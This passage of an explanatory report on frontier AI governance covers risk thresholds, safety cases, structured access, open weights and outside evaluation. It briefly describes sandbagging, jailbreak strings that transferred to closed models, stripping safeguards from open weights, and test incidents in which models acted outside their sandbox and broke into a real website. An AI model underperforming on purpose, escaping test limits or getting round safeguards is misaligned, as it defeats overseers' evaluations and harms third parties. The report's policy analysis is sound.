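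Koessler and colleagues prefer risk thresholds in principle because they concern the harm itself. A capability threshold may restrict a harmless ability or unintentionally allow far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. Risk thresholds express both risks in the same units. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide later that whatever risk it found is acceptable. And a regulator can set the limit and let companies find the cheapest way to meet it.

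The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which hold the intelligence about who might misuse them. Under a firm limit, companies also have an incentive to produce low estimates, which are easy to defend because estimating the risks involves guesswork. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that different assessors each judge one stage of an attack so that none controls the overall estimate. Someone must also decide how much risk is worth accepting for the benefits of AI, which is a question of values. They regard governments as the most legitimate bodies to decide this, and note that companies already do so implicitly whenever they release a model.

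The researchers propose a compromise in which companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. A company first chooses a risk limit. It then maps the ways a capability could lead to harm and works out how capable a model could become before the risk exceeded that limit.

Righetti's figures can show how this might work. Suppose Company A will accept a rise of at most 0.17 percentage points in the yearly probability of an epidemic. In Righetti's scenario, a rise of ten points in the share of science graduates with the laboratory skills goes with a rise of 0.85 points in that probability. If the two moved in proportion, which simplifies Righetti's model, Company A would reach its limit when the share had risen by two points:

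10 × 0.17 ÷ 0.85 = 2

Company A could set its capability threshold at 2 points and look for an effect of that size in a trial. But the right threshold would be 20 points if Righetti's estimate were ten times too high, and 0.2 points if it were ten times too low. Errors of that size are quite possible, so Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. For example, crossing a risk threshold might oblige the company to tell its board or run more tests.

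The limit also has to match the risks the company counts. American regulators once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch, and later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together. Similarly, a limit that covers only lone attackers should be stricter than one that covers every kind of misuse. The company must also choose a baseline, which includes deciding whether to count the risk that competitors' models already create.

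### What a wider group of experts thought

In autumn 2024, Schuett and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, asked experts many of these questions. They invited 379 people, most of them from the OECD's network, and 166 took part. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, respondents rated 98 statements on the same scale as in the 2023 survey, from −2 to 2.

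Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54). They firmly rejected letting companies alone set thresholds (−1.43) and more mildly rejected letting governments alone do so (−0.42). Nearly a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical. Respondents were also divided over thresholds based on training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. Koessler and colleagues would use compute thresholds only as a first filter for models that need closer attention.

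The survey included the GovAI paper's central idea, that developers should base capability thresholds on risk thresholds. Private-sector respondents were neutral on average (−0.08), while the others leaned towards it (0.70). Private-sector respondents were also less keen on telling an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.50, against 1.33 for the others). Only about 25 respondents said they worked in the private sector, which includes far more than frontier developers, and with 98 statements some gaps like these would appear by chance. The results are still a reason to doubt that companies will adopt the method unprompted.

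A threshold is also of little use if the company ignores it. In Uuk and colleagues' 2024 survey on risk-reduction measures, several experts thought thresholds useful, especially for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but doubted that companies under competitive pressure would stop when they crossed one.

### Arguing that a model is safe enough

The company now has test results, a rough estimate and one or more limits, and must decide whether they justify release. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the company write a safety case, which argues that the system as a whole is safe. The reviewer treats the system as unsafe until convinced by the argument. The method spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics argued that companies were following design rules without examining whether their systems were safe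 as a whole.

A safety case has four parts: the scope in which it applies, the objective the system must meet, the argument that it meets it, and the evidence. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for a model that anyone with a free account can use through an interface. The objective is that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. They offer this limit only as an illustration, and no developer could show with present methods that a model meets it. The increase in Righetti's scenario is 85,000 times larger than this limit, and even that increase is very uncertain.

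*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by stating its objective in words: that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The paper, by researchers from GovAI and the UK AI Safety Institute, sets out an inability argument, which holds that the model could not do serious harm even without safeguards. In simplified form, the argument has five steps.

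1. The company separates familiar kinds of attack from new ones. It tests for the familiar kinds before release, and afterwards watches for new ones.
2. It picks the easiest attacks that would do unacceptable harm. One example is a person with some technical knowledge who, with the model's help, can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as an apprentice in cybersecurity. If the model cannot help with the easiest attacks, it probably cannot help with harder ones.
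3. It chooses test tasks that stand in for the real attack. These are often "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must find a string of characters hidden in a computer system.
4. It runs the tests, and the model scores below the level of the apprentice.
5. It shows that the testers drew out the model's full ability, so that the low score reflects what the model can do.

The conclusion depends on all five steps. If each had an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all five were right would be only 59%. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, and suggest that later work assign probabilities. Their template is useful even without probabilities because it shows reviewers exactly which claim to challenge, whereas low test scores alone leave most of these claims unstated.

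### How an inability argument fails

The most common way for the argument to fail is weak elicitation, meaning that testers do too little to draw out what the model can do. A model may do badly because the testers gave it clumsy instructions or no access to tools such as a web browser. Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep improving the instructions, tools and extra training until further work brings little gain. Even then, a hostile state may have better training data than the developer. The developer also has a commercial reason to choose tasks that its model fails. The paper proposes independent review and cautious thresholds, which leave a margin between the measured ability and a dangerous one.

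A model may also recognise a test and deliberately do badly, perhaps to avoid restrictions, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues considered this very unlikely in the models of November 2024, but a developer could not rely on that judgement in a safety case for a much newer model. Their main check is to train the model further on examples of the task done well, which should reveal any ability it has been hiding. This can fail if the examples are a poor fit for the model or if the training does not carry over to new tasks.

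A correct result can also go out of date as users write better instructions and connect the model to new tools, or as the developer trains it further. Buhl and colleagues' sketch therefore includes a margin for one year of expected improvements in tools and instructions, and for additional training that uses over 10% of the computation spent on the original training. Once the model passes either margin, the developer must write a new safety case. This works only if the developer keeps measuring and is willing to withdraw the model, and Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that companies have strong reasons not to. A developer can hardly withdraw a model that anyone can download, so the safety case for such a model has to cover a much longer period.

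Critics in other industries have long argued that safety cases can give false assurance because an adequate one is so hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues report that there is little empirical evidence that the method works, although practitioners mostly consider it effective. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticised safety-case work on AI alignment for neglecting how risks develop over a system's whole life. The criticism is fair for a safety case written only for the release decision, which the cyber template mainly supports. It applies less well to Buhl and colleagues' approach, because they recommend that developers begin the safety case during development and keep updating it after release.

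### Reporting the tests, and what they can still rule out

Outsiders can judge an inability argument only if they know how the company ran its tests, and developers' published reports often leave this out. For example, OpenAI evaluated its o3 model on a public biology test but replaced the multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones. That may have made the test more realistic, but readers cannot interpret the score without a full account of the changes.

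After consulting 23 experts, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models. Two of the eight authors were at GovAI, and others worked at the testing organisations METR and SecureBio. Under the standard, a developer should explain which danger each test concerns, how it built and graded the test, which version of the model it used and how hard it tried to draw out the model's abilities. It should also give the results with their uncertainty, compare them with human performance where possible, and explain how it reached its conclusions.

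Several items concern the weak points of an inability argument. The developer should state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and whether it decided in advance what would change its mind. It should disclose which safeguards were active during the test, since a model that refuses to answer can look less able than it is. It should also report how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreement among them. If publishing the details would help an attacker, the developer can show them to an independent body and publish that body's statement.

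STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could score well by clearly describing a poor test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025. All three predate STREAM, so any gaps in them would show what the standard might change, not that a company had violated it.

An inability argument fails once the model gains the ability in question, even if reporting improves. Buhl and colleagues expected models to reach this point eventually, and the evidence suggests that in biology they reached it quickly. Righetti's report quotes a 2025 OpenAI warning that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In its annual report for that year, GovAI wrote that language models had already crossed capability thresholds that experts in the forecasting exercise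 had not expected them to cross until after 2030.

Righetti defines the dangerous level by the result of a randomised trial with people, because a high test score does not prove that novices would succeed in a laboratory. A high score still prevents the developer from using the test to rule out the danger. The developer must instead argue that its safeguards will hold or that the model will reliably behave well, and in 2024 Buhl and colleagues found no well-established methods for supporting either claim. Safeguards against misuse also depend on how the developer releases the model.

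## Choosing how to release a model: structured access

A safety case that relies on safeguards against misuse fails once the developer publishes the weights, because other people can then remove the safeguards. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued that developers of powerful models should keep the weights private and offer structured access instead. Shevlane reasoned from a few cases and ran no experiments, so the proposal has to be judged by how well its distinctions work in practice.

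### A file and a tool

AI researchers were already debating "publication norms", meaning which code, models and findings to publish and which to hold back. Shevlane thought the debate missed an option because it treated models only as information. A trained model is a file of numbers that people can read, copy and pass on, but on the right computers it is also a tool that can finish an essay or sort social media posts by political leaning. A developer can let someone use the tool without handing over the file, much as a keycard lets a visitor into certain rooms of a building.

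Publishing only part of the information does not achieve this. Partial disclosure works for plain facts. A hospital, for example, can share some details of a patient's record and keep the rest private. But know-how about a technology serves good and bad purposes alike, so anyone who gets enough of it to use the technology can use it for any purpose.

Microsoft's researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot that sometimes gave offensive replies. They published the model but left out the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users who found a substitute online could use the model in full, offensive replies included, and other users couldn't use it at all. Shevlane allowed that people who took this trouble might be more responsible on average, but considered leaving out the code a very imprecise way to select users.

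OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, by publishing the smaller versions first. It expected them to write less convincing fake news, but they were also worse at other tasks. Shevlane does not count either case as structured access, because both developers gave people files to run and alter as they liked, and then had no control over how they were used.

Developers also cannot take information back once they have shared it, and the people who receive it can pass it on. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved case by case. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports that someone leaked the weights onto the internet a week later. Shevlane concluded that developers should let people use a model without giving them the file.

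OpenAI was using structured access before Shevlane wrote about it. In June 2020 it opened GPT-3 to approved users through a web page and an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. It chose this approach partly for commercial reasons and partly because it feared that people would use a published model to mass-produce disinformation. Google offered approved customers a similar service for face recognition, which could identify only a fixed set of celebrities. Shevlane named the practice, explained why it worked and suggested how to extend it. The later spread of hosted models is therefore weak evidence of the paper's influence, especially since companies that sell access to a model have a business reason to keep its weights private.

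### Controls on use and on copying

Structured access needs two sets of controls. The first set, use controls, determines who may use the model and for what. The developer can build these into the software or into its procedures for dealing with customers. For example, a developer that doesn't want people to use a language model for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data, though this would also make the model less useful to medical students. Or it could ask customers about their plans and turn away those who want a diagnostic tool.

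OpenAI's rules for GPT-3 were mostly procedural. They allowed low-risk uses such as picking out keywords, banned uses such as spam, and required case-by-case review for uses such as writing social media posts. Companies that built products on GPT-3 could add their own limits. To make a chatbot that discussed only mathematics, a company could put a few sample exchanges before each user's question, including one in which the chatbot declined to answer a question about American politics. The model would then tend to continue the pattern. OpenAI could see the prompts, so in theory it could notice if the company removed the limit.

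Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting round these rules by altering the model or building their own. Someone with the weights can retrain the model to restore an ability that the developer left out. If they have the training code and data, they can repeat the training without the parts that discouraged unsafe behaviour, then share the result with anyone. The developer must therefore keep the weights, code and data private and protect them from theft.

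Both sets of controls are much weaker when the model runs on the user's own computer. Developers sometimes have no alternative, since a self-driving car, for example, cannot depend on a constant internet connection. Shevlane describes three techniques for protecting such local copies:

- The developer trains a smaller, simpler model on the original's outputs and releases that instead. It hides the original's structure and is harder to adapt.
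- The developer adds extra weights that leave the model's performance unchanged but ruin it if anyone alters them.
- The developer trains the model to work well only with a secret key, which can sit in protected hardware.

Shevlane still called local control an uphill struggle, because the developer cannot watch what users do or easily stop them. In 2023, Seger and colleagues knew of no reliable way to keep safeguards in place once a model's weights were public.

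A developer that runs the model on its own servers can check who its users are, limit how many requests they send, watch for misuse, and later change the rules or withdraw access. It can also let customers adapt the model with training data it has inspected, and give approved researchers deeper access than ordinary users. This requires infrastructure that a university laboratory may be unable to afford. Shevlane suggested a shared platform that would host models from many developers, with its own experts deciding who could use which capabilities.

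### Who should decide

One objection to structured access is that it gives a few companies control over who can use a powerful technology. They have a commercial interest in those decisions and may not have to justify them to anyone. Shevlane replied that open release does not distribute power the way its supporters assume, and that governments could set the terms of access.

The argument about power uses the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between freedom and power. Someone who downloads a model gains the freedom to use it as they like, but no power over how others use it. "Democratising" AI can mean letting many people use it or letting them decide together how it should be used. Open release achieves the first but can prevent the second, because a community cannot enforce common rules on copies it does not control.

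This is right but incomplete, because Hohfeld's scheme also includes immunities, which prevent others from changing a person's legal position. A downloaded model gives its user something similar in practice, since the developer cannot raise the price, forbid a use or switch the model off. Under structured access, the user loses that protection and does not automatically gain a vote. Shevlane accepted that users would gain real influence only if structured access were part of a wider system of governance. So neither open release nor structured access alone gives people a say over common rules.

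Shevlane also doubted that wider availability would mainly help the weak. Anyone can buy handcuffs, but the police benefit most because the law allows them to make arrests. Similarly, an employee cannot turn workplace surveillance software on the boss. This argument is more convincing for technologies that depend on legal authority or large collections of data than for a model that finds software flaws, because a small firm could use it to protect its own systems. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to such a model, Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). By early June 2026 Anthropic had extended access to more than 200 companies and governments, leaving others to defend themselves with weaker tools.

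Shevlane's other reply compared developers to shops that sell alcohol. Governments do not let shops decide whether to serve children, and they could likewise set rules for access to AI. This idea was tested in June 2026, just after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and offered selected customers Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw). The US Commerce Department then ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models, and Anthropic shut the models off for everyone.

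The government lifted the order on 30 June, less than three weeks later. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with an improved classifier, an automated filter that detects and blocks harmful requests. According to Anthropic, the new classifier stopped Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

Shevlane was therefore right that a government can control access to a hosted model. The same order could not have retrieved copies from people's own computers. However, the government did not act like a licensing authority with published rules. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved customers that month at the government's request. Axios' *Trump administration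 lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described the regulatory environment as "ad hoc". Some control had passed from a company to one country's executive branch, and the model's users, many of them abroad, had no more say than before.

### The dispute over open release

Seger and colleagues accepted that open-source development had brought large net benefits for most software and most AI so far. Outsiders can examine an open model, more people can improve it, and no single company controls it. But they argued that the risks could outweigh these benefits for some highly capable models likely to appear soon, so developers should not release such models openly, "at least not initially". They called a model "open-source" if the public can download its architecture and weights for free, whatever the licence permits, because a licence will not deter criminals. Many people call these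 models "open-weight", since the developer may keep the training data and code private.

Their case rests on a difference between models and ordinary software. When many people can read a program's code, they find faults and the maintainers fix them, which usually helps defenders more than attackers. Finding a dangerous fault in a model takes more time and money, and fixing it is often difficult. Even when the developer produces an improved version, nobody has to install it, and a criminal who benefits from the fault has good reason to keep using the old one.

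Removing safeguards can be very easy. According to Seger and colleagues, users of the image generator Stable Diffusion could disable its safety filter by deleting one line of code. Training a model further to add dangerous skills is harder because it requires suitable data and computing power, though Seger and colleagues judged that a graduate-level machine learning course would provide enough knowledge.

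Open weights can also expose closed models to attack. Researchers used two open models, Vicuna-7B and LLaMA-2, to generate strings of characters that made a model comply with harmful requests. The same strings worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose weights were private. Keeping a model's weights private therefore does not fully protect it from attacks developed on other models. The finding also supports the case for openness, because researchers needed open weights to discover the weakness, and developers of closed models could then work on fixing it.

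Seger and colleagues want developers to consider options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. A developer can release a model in stages, publish some components without the weights, or give researchers and auditors special access. They also recommend involving the public in decisions about AI, but acknowledge that all these alternatives have shortcomings. Before publishing any weights, the developer should assess both what the model can already do and what others could make it do through further training.

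Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, argues that open models give people independence. Its *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) opens with three examples of people who did not need a company's permission: a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease on a phone without a signal, and a Swiss public consortium that released a national model along with its data and code. These are good reasons to publish many models, but they do not rebut Seger and colleagues' argument, which covers only models capable enough to cause extreme harm.

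The case for independence is stronger for the most capable models. A foreign hospital or software company that depended on Fable 5 in June 2026 lost access to it because of a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. A downloaded model would have kept working. Governments have the same reason to avoid relying on a model that another government can have switched off, and structured access in its present form does not protect them from this.

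Defenders can also argue that the risk of a release should be measured by how much it adds to what people can already do. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, publishing another gives them little. This is a strong argument for releasing a model that is no better than those already available, but it does not justify releasing the first model to reach a dangerous level of ability. Small additions can also add up to a large increase if each developer compares its model only with the previous release. Since nobody can recall published weights, the first developer to reach a dangerous level has good reason to wait, but that reason weakens as others publish comparable models.

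### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

A company can vary access without changing the model, as Anthropic does with its current models. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026). Anthropic offers Fable to all paying users with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and offers Mythos with looser safeguards to vetted users who do security work or life sciences research.

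When Fable's safeguards flag a request, another model usually answers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* names the older Opus 4.8 as the replacement for cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 for biology requests. This is a software control of the kind Shevlane described, except that the user gets a weaker model instead of a refusal. Anthropic also keeps users' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse.

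Access to Mythos for security work depends more on procedures. The table uses the tiers in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated in October 2026, and adds Fable for comparison.

| Type of access | Who can get it | Security work it allows | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | Paying users | Everyday tasks such as reviewing code and patching known flaws | No application |
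| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to incidents, analysing malicious software, confirming vulnerabilities | Identity or business check, secure login |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attempts to break into systems, writing exploits | Up to 75 users, background checks, evidence of relevant work |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised high-risk tests of systems such as power grids | Up to 25 users, review in collaboration with the US government |

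A bank's security team and a student could send the same question to the same model and get different answers. Anthropic can treat them differently only because it runs the model itself.

The safeguards seem to have little effect on users' work outside the restricted subjects. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened, but this one is small enough to be chance, since Anthropic gave a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points for the earlier Fable 5.1 on the same test. Anthropic published only Mythos's scores on its two cybersecurity tests, so readers cannot tell from them how much ability Fable's users lose in cybersecurity.

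Legitimate users face other problems. After the June dispute, Anthropic admitted that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine programming. By September, the cybersecurity safeguards intervened around 60% less often per session in its coding product, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. This was partly because Anthropic now allowed Fable to look for vulnerabilities, though still not to write exploits for them. Research biologists still got answers from the weaker model unless they joined the access programme.

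The arrangement also shows why the objection about power persists. Anthropic decides who qualifies, and it may narrow or withdraw access to the security programme in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can apply again after seven days, but Anthropic's description of the programme mentions no appeal to an outside body. Shevlane had suggested that a neutral third party make such decisions. The closest equivalent in Anthropic's programme is the US government's role in reviewing top-tier applications.

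### What a lead of a few months is worth

Anthropic can control access to its own model but not to its competitors', and the best downloadable models are not far behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in May 2026 that since January they had trailed by an average of four months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days as of 3 December.

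The gap appears to be wider for hacking skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the leading downloadable model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

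These estimates also depend on which benchmarks are used. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and reports that open models trail the frontier by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Public questions can leak into training data, so the public results may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. Even ten months is short compared with the time it takes to pass a law or replace old equipment in a power grid.

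Structured access can itself help competitors catch up. In distillation, someone sends a model many requests and trains another model on the answers. Shevlane foresaw this and suggested limiting the number of requests. Suppose Company A allows each account 1,000 requests a day. A competitor with 5,000 fake accounts could still collect five million answers a day:

5,000 × 1,000 = 5,000,000

Anthropic says distillers often use thousands of fake accounts. It considers distillation a safety risk because someone could release the copied abilities without adequate safeguards. In September 2026 it closed off one method of extracting Claude's reasoning. New API accounts could no longer edit the earlier part of a conversation while keeping the record of Claude's thinking.

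Distillation exposes a weakness in the distinction between a tool and information, because every answer a tool gives is also information that can be used to train a copy of it. The copy does not have the original weights and may be worse. If Fable sends dangerous questions to a weaker model, a distiller also cannot collect Fable's own answers to them. But the copy may still gain general skill at programming or planning, which its owner could direct towards harmful tasks with further training. A developer that sells answers to the public can make copying slower and more expensive, but cannot prevent it entirely.

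Competitors would eventually catch up even without copying. Seger and colleagues cite estimates that GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020 and that an equivalent model would have cost about $450,000 by September 2022. They also warn that a model need not be at the frontier to be dangerous. If a certain level of ability is enough to help someone start an epidemic, a downloadable model that reaches that level six months after the frontier is just as dangerous.

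For that kind of danger, structured access only delays the problem, and the delay is useful only if people prepare during it. It may do more against cyberattacks, where much depends on whether defenders have better tools than attackers. A security team with Mythos can find and repair flaws before a similar model becomes available for download, and each new version could renew that advantage. The benefit depends on many defenders having access and on organisations installing the repairs, since a hospital running outdated software remains exposed to flaws that its supplier has already fixed.

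The lead also affects how strict the safeguards need to be. Fable sends flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, which Chinese open-weight models rivalled by late June 2026, according to Axios. Opus 4.8's answers therefore probably give attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic has more reason to restrict abilities that no open-weight model has yet, and it would need to review those restrictions as other models catch up.

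Defenders can't fix a biological vulnerability within a few months, as they can with a software update. Controls on the materials an attacker needs may therefore last longer than controls on the model. Shevlane compared structured access to how laboratories that make DNA for customers screen orders, and noted a proposal to build locks into DNA-making machines. An attacker who needed made-to-order DNA would still have to get past these checks, whichever model had helped plan the attack.

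## What outside scrutiny needs: access, independence and expertise

A developer that keeps a model's weights private also controls who can examine the model closely. METR (formerly ARC Evals), a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated DeepSeek and Qwen models in 2025 without the companies' involvement. It could do this because anyone can download those models' weights. METR cannot test an unreleased model from OpenAI or Anthropic unless the company agrees.

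In *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) listed six requirements for outside scrutiny of large language models: access, a searching attitude, proportionality to the risks, independence, resources and expertise (ASPIRE). Eight of the ten authors were at GovAI.

### Why a developer's own account is not enough

A company may hide what it knows about the harm its products do. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of tobacco companies, which for about fifty years concealed evidence that their products were harmful. A company may also be unaware of the harm, either because it prefers not to look too hard or because even an honest team cannot explore everything that a general-purpose model might do. Rumman Chowdhury, who co-wrote the ASPIRE paper, told a Stanford workshop that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according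 to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*.

Outsiders therefore have to check the developer's claims and look for problems it missed. They can check some claims from documents, but they have to work with the model to find new problems. They also need information that the developer doesn't hold. For example, researchers would need data from social media companies to learn how widely AI-written disinformation spreads.

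Poor scrutiny can be worse than none if it makes people feel safe. Enron's auditors missed a huge fraud because they were too close to the company's managers, had reasons not to criticise them and followed formulaic standards. The committee overseeing the auditors also lacked expertise and resources.

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) considers the science too young for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe. And even good scrutiny only helps if its findings change someone's decision, which may require a regulator with the power to delay a release.

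### What each kind of access makes possible

Examiners need much more access than a chat window gives. They have to send a model thousands of prompts automatically, train it further and test versions without safety training. Those versions show what users could get if the safeguards failed. Bucknall and Trager reviewed 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers to work out what access examiners need. The table simplifies their five kinds of access.

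| Kind of access | What the researcher can do | Research it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Send many prompts and read the answers, ideally with the probability of each word | Testing what a model does and how well it resists attacks |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | Finding hidden abilities, making models more honest or helpful |
| Inspecting | See the weights, or the activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it handles a prompt | Studying how a model reaches its answers |
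| Modifying | Change those numbers, for instance by switching off part of the model | Testing whether that part causes a behaviour |
| Background information | Learn about the training data and method, compare related models | Explaining why a model has an ability, predicting what larger models will do |

Output probabilities help with rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts. A tester who asks 100 times will probably never see it:

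0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

That is a 90% chance of missing an answer that would appear regularly among thousands of users. A tester who can see the probability of each successive word, or part of a word, can multiply these to calculate how likely the answer is without waiting for it to appear. This works only for answers the tester has thought of, and the same dangerous advice can be worded in many ways.

Missing background information about a model can invalidate a study's conclusions. Bucknall and Trager describe a researcher who explained a model's behaviour by assuming that its developer had trained it on human ratings of its answers. After publication, several credible sources told the researcher that the developer hadn't done this, so the explanation no longer applied.

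Five of the 15 papers on evaluation relied solely on a company's API, but none of the 19 on alignment (making models behave as people intend) or the 25 on models' internal workings did. Researchers in those two areas mostly used their own organisation's models or downloadable ones. These counts are weak evidence of what research outsiders gave up, because Bucknall and Trager built their sample from the publications of five organisations, including three frontier developers, and papers citing those publications. The interviews are better evidence. Seven of the 12 researchers, all of them academics, said a lack of access could decide whether they pursued a project.

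Bucknall and Trager recommend that developers build a research API, which would extend Shevlane's structured access from customers to researchers. Researchers could use it to see output probabilities, train models further and study families of related models. Old versions would stay available so that others could repeat an experiment. An independent board could decide which researchers to trust with sensitive information, though those researchers might then be unable to publish everything they learned.

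One sign of poor access is that examiners have to take the developer's word for the things they most need to check. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, it wanted to be sure it had not badly underestimated the model. METR wrote that many of its checks relied on OpenAI's assurances that METR had not missed any useful tools or techniques. *Model access for third-parties* warns that the gap between what developers' staff can use and what outsiders can use may grow.

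### Keeping deeper access secure

Access that helps an examiner can also help a thief or a competitor. A model's output probabilities, for example, can reveal details of its size and structure. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, rated these risks after consulting 39 experts. They wrote the paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google.

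Permission to change a model's internals was judged the most dangerous kind of access, since someone could use it to plant a hidden flaw or remove the safeguards. Permission to read the weights was rated as carrying a high risk of theft. Even ordinary queries were rated as carrying a high risk that someone would find a way round the safeguards. The ratings are expert judgements, and most of the incidents cited in the paper did not involve outside evaluations, so the ratings are more useful for choosing precautions than for deciding whether to let examiners in.

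Many of the precautions are standard in computer security. A developer can let examiners analyse the weights inside protected hardware that prevents them from copying anything out. It can also log each session and issue passwords that expire when the work ends. Examiners can screen their staff and store results securely. Charnock and colleagues add that a developer can appoint one person to coordinate the evaluation, so that it takes less of other employees' time.

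Hurel and colleagues' paper covers only risks that people cause, deliberately or by accident. Two incidents in July 2026 showed that the model under test can also be a danger. In one, UK AISI had given models internet access during a hacking exercise and turned off filters that would have blocked some of their actions. Models from OpenAI and another developer then acted outside the simulated network. In the other, a setup error connected models to the internet during an exercise run by the security company Irregular. The fictional target shared its name with a real website, and an OpenAI model broke into that site.

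OpenAI (2026) promised to review how it agrees on the scope of such tests, internet access and the conditions for stopping them. Testers lower the safeguards and make the conditions realistic to find out what an attacker could do, but this also makes an escape more harmful. Excluding outside testers would not remove the danger, since OpenAI drew the same lesson from a recent incident of its own involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

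### A searching attitude, and protection for people who find flaws

A standard set of questions makes models easy to compare, but it covers only known dangers and quickly goes out of date. Anderljung and colleagues want examiners to try to "break" a model, by provoking bad behaviour, and to "stretch" it, by finding the most it can do. They see such examiners as closer to scientists than to auditors. A developer or regulator could encourage this approach by having several teams examine the same model and rewarding those that find faults. Standards could name the dangers to look for and let examiners choose the methods. If examiners run the same tests on every model and report nothing unexpected, they may not have searched thoroughly.

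Fear of legal trouble also discourages outside researchers from testing models. A researcher who asks a released model for help with a cyberattack, to see whether it will refuse, looks much like a criminal doing the same. The developer might close the researcher's account or take legal action. Anderljung and colleagues recommend safe harbours, rules that protect people who test models in good faith. They argue that without these protections, examiners may keep to checklists to avoid blame for honest mistakes.

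Hurel and colleagues would put such protection into the contract between the developer and the evaluator. That would help an organisation like METR, but not a student who has no contract and finds a flaw in a public chatbot. Protecting the student would take a public promise from the developer or a change in the law. Either would need to define good faith, for example by requiring researchers to leave other people's systems alone and to report what they find.

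Computer security already has a routine, called coordinated disclosure, for reporting flaws. The finder tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. Hurel and colleagues want evaluators and AI developers to agree on similar procedures. Evaluators would also have to tell the developer about any dangerous capability within a fixed number of hours.

AI models fit this routine imperfectly. Models are often harder to repair than software, so a fixed deadline could lead the finder to publish a flaw before the developer has fixed it. The flaw may also affect other companies' models, as happened with the strings of characters that worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude. A duty to tell only one developer would leave the others exposed, and a confidentiality agreement could prevent the finder from warning them. The agreement should therefore also specify who else the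 finder may tell, and what happens if the developer does nothing.

### Matching scrutiny to the risk and the stage

Proportionality means examining riskier models more closely. Nobody knows exactly what a model can do before testing it, so Anderljung and colleagues suggest starting from a forecast based on earlier models, then adjusting. A new training method, a large number of expected users or a sensitive use such as medicine would all justify more scrutiny. Aviation regulators similarly spend more effort on a new aircraft than on changes to an existing design.

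Charnock and colleagues offer three levels of access that could serve this purpose:

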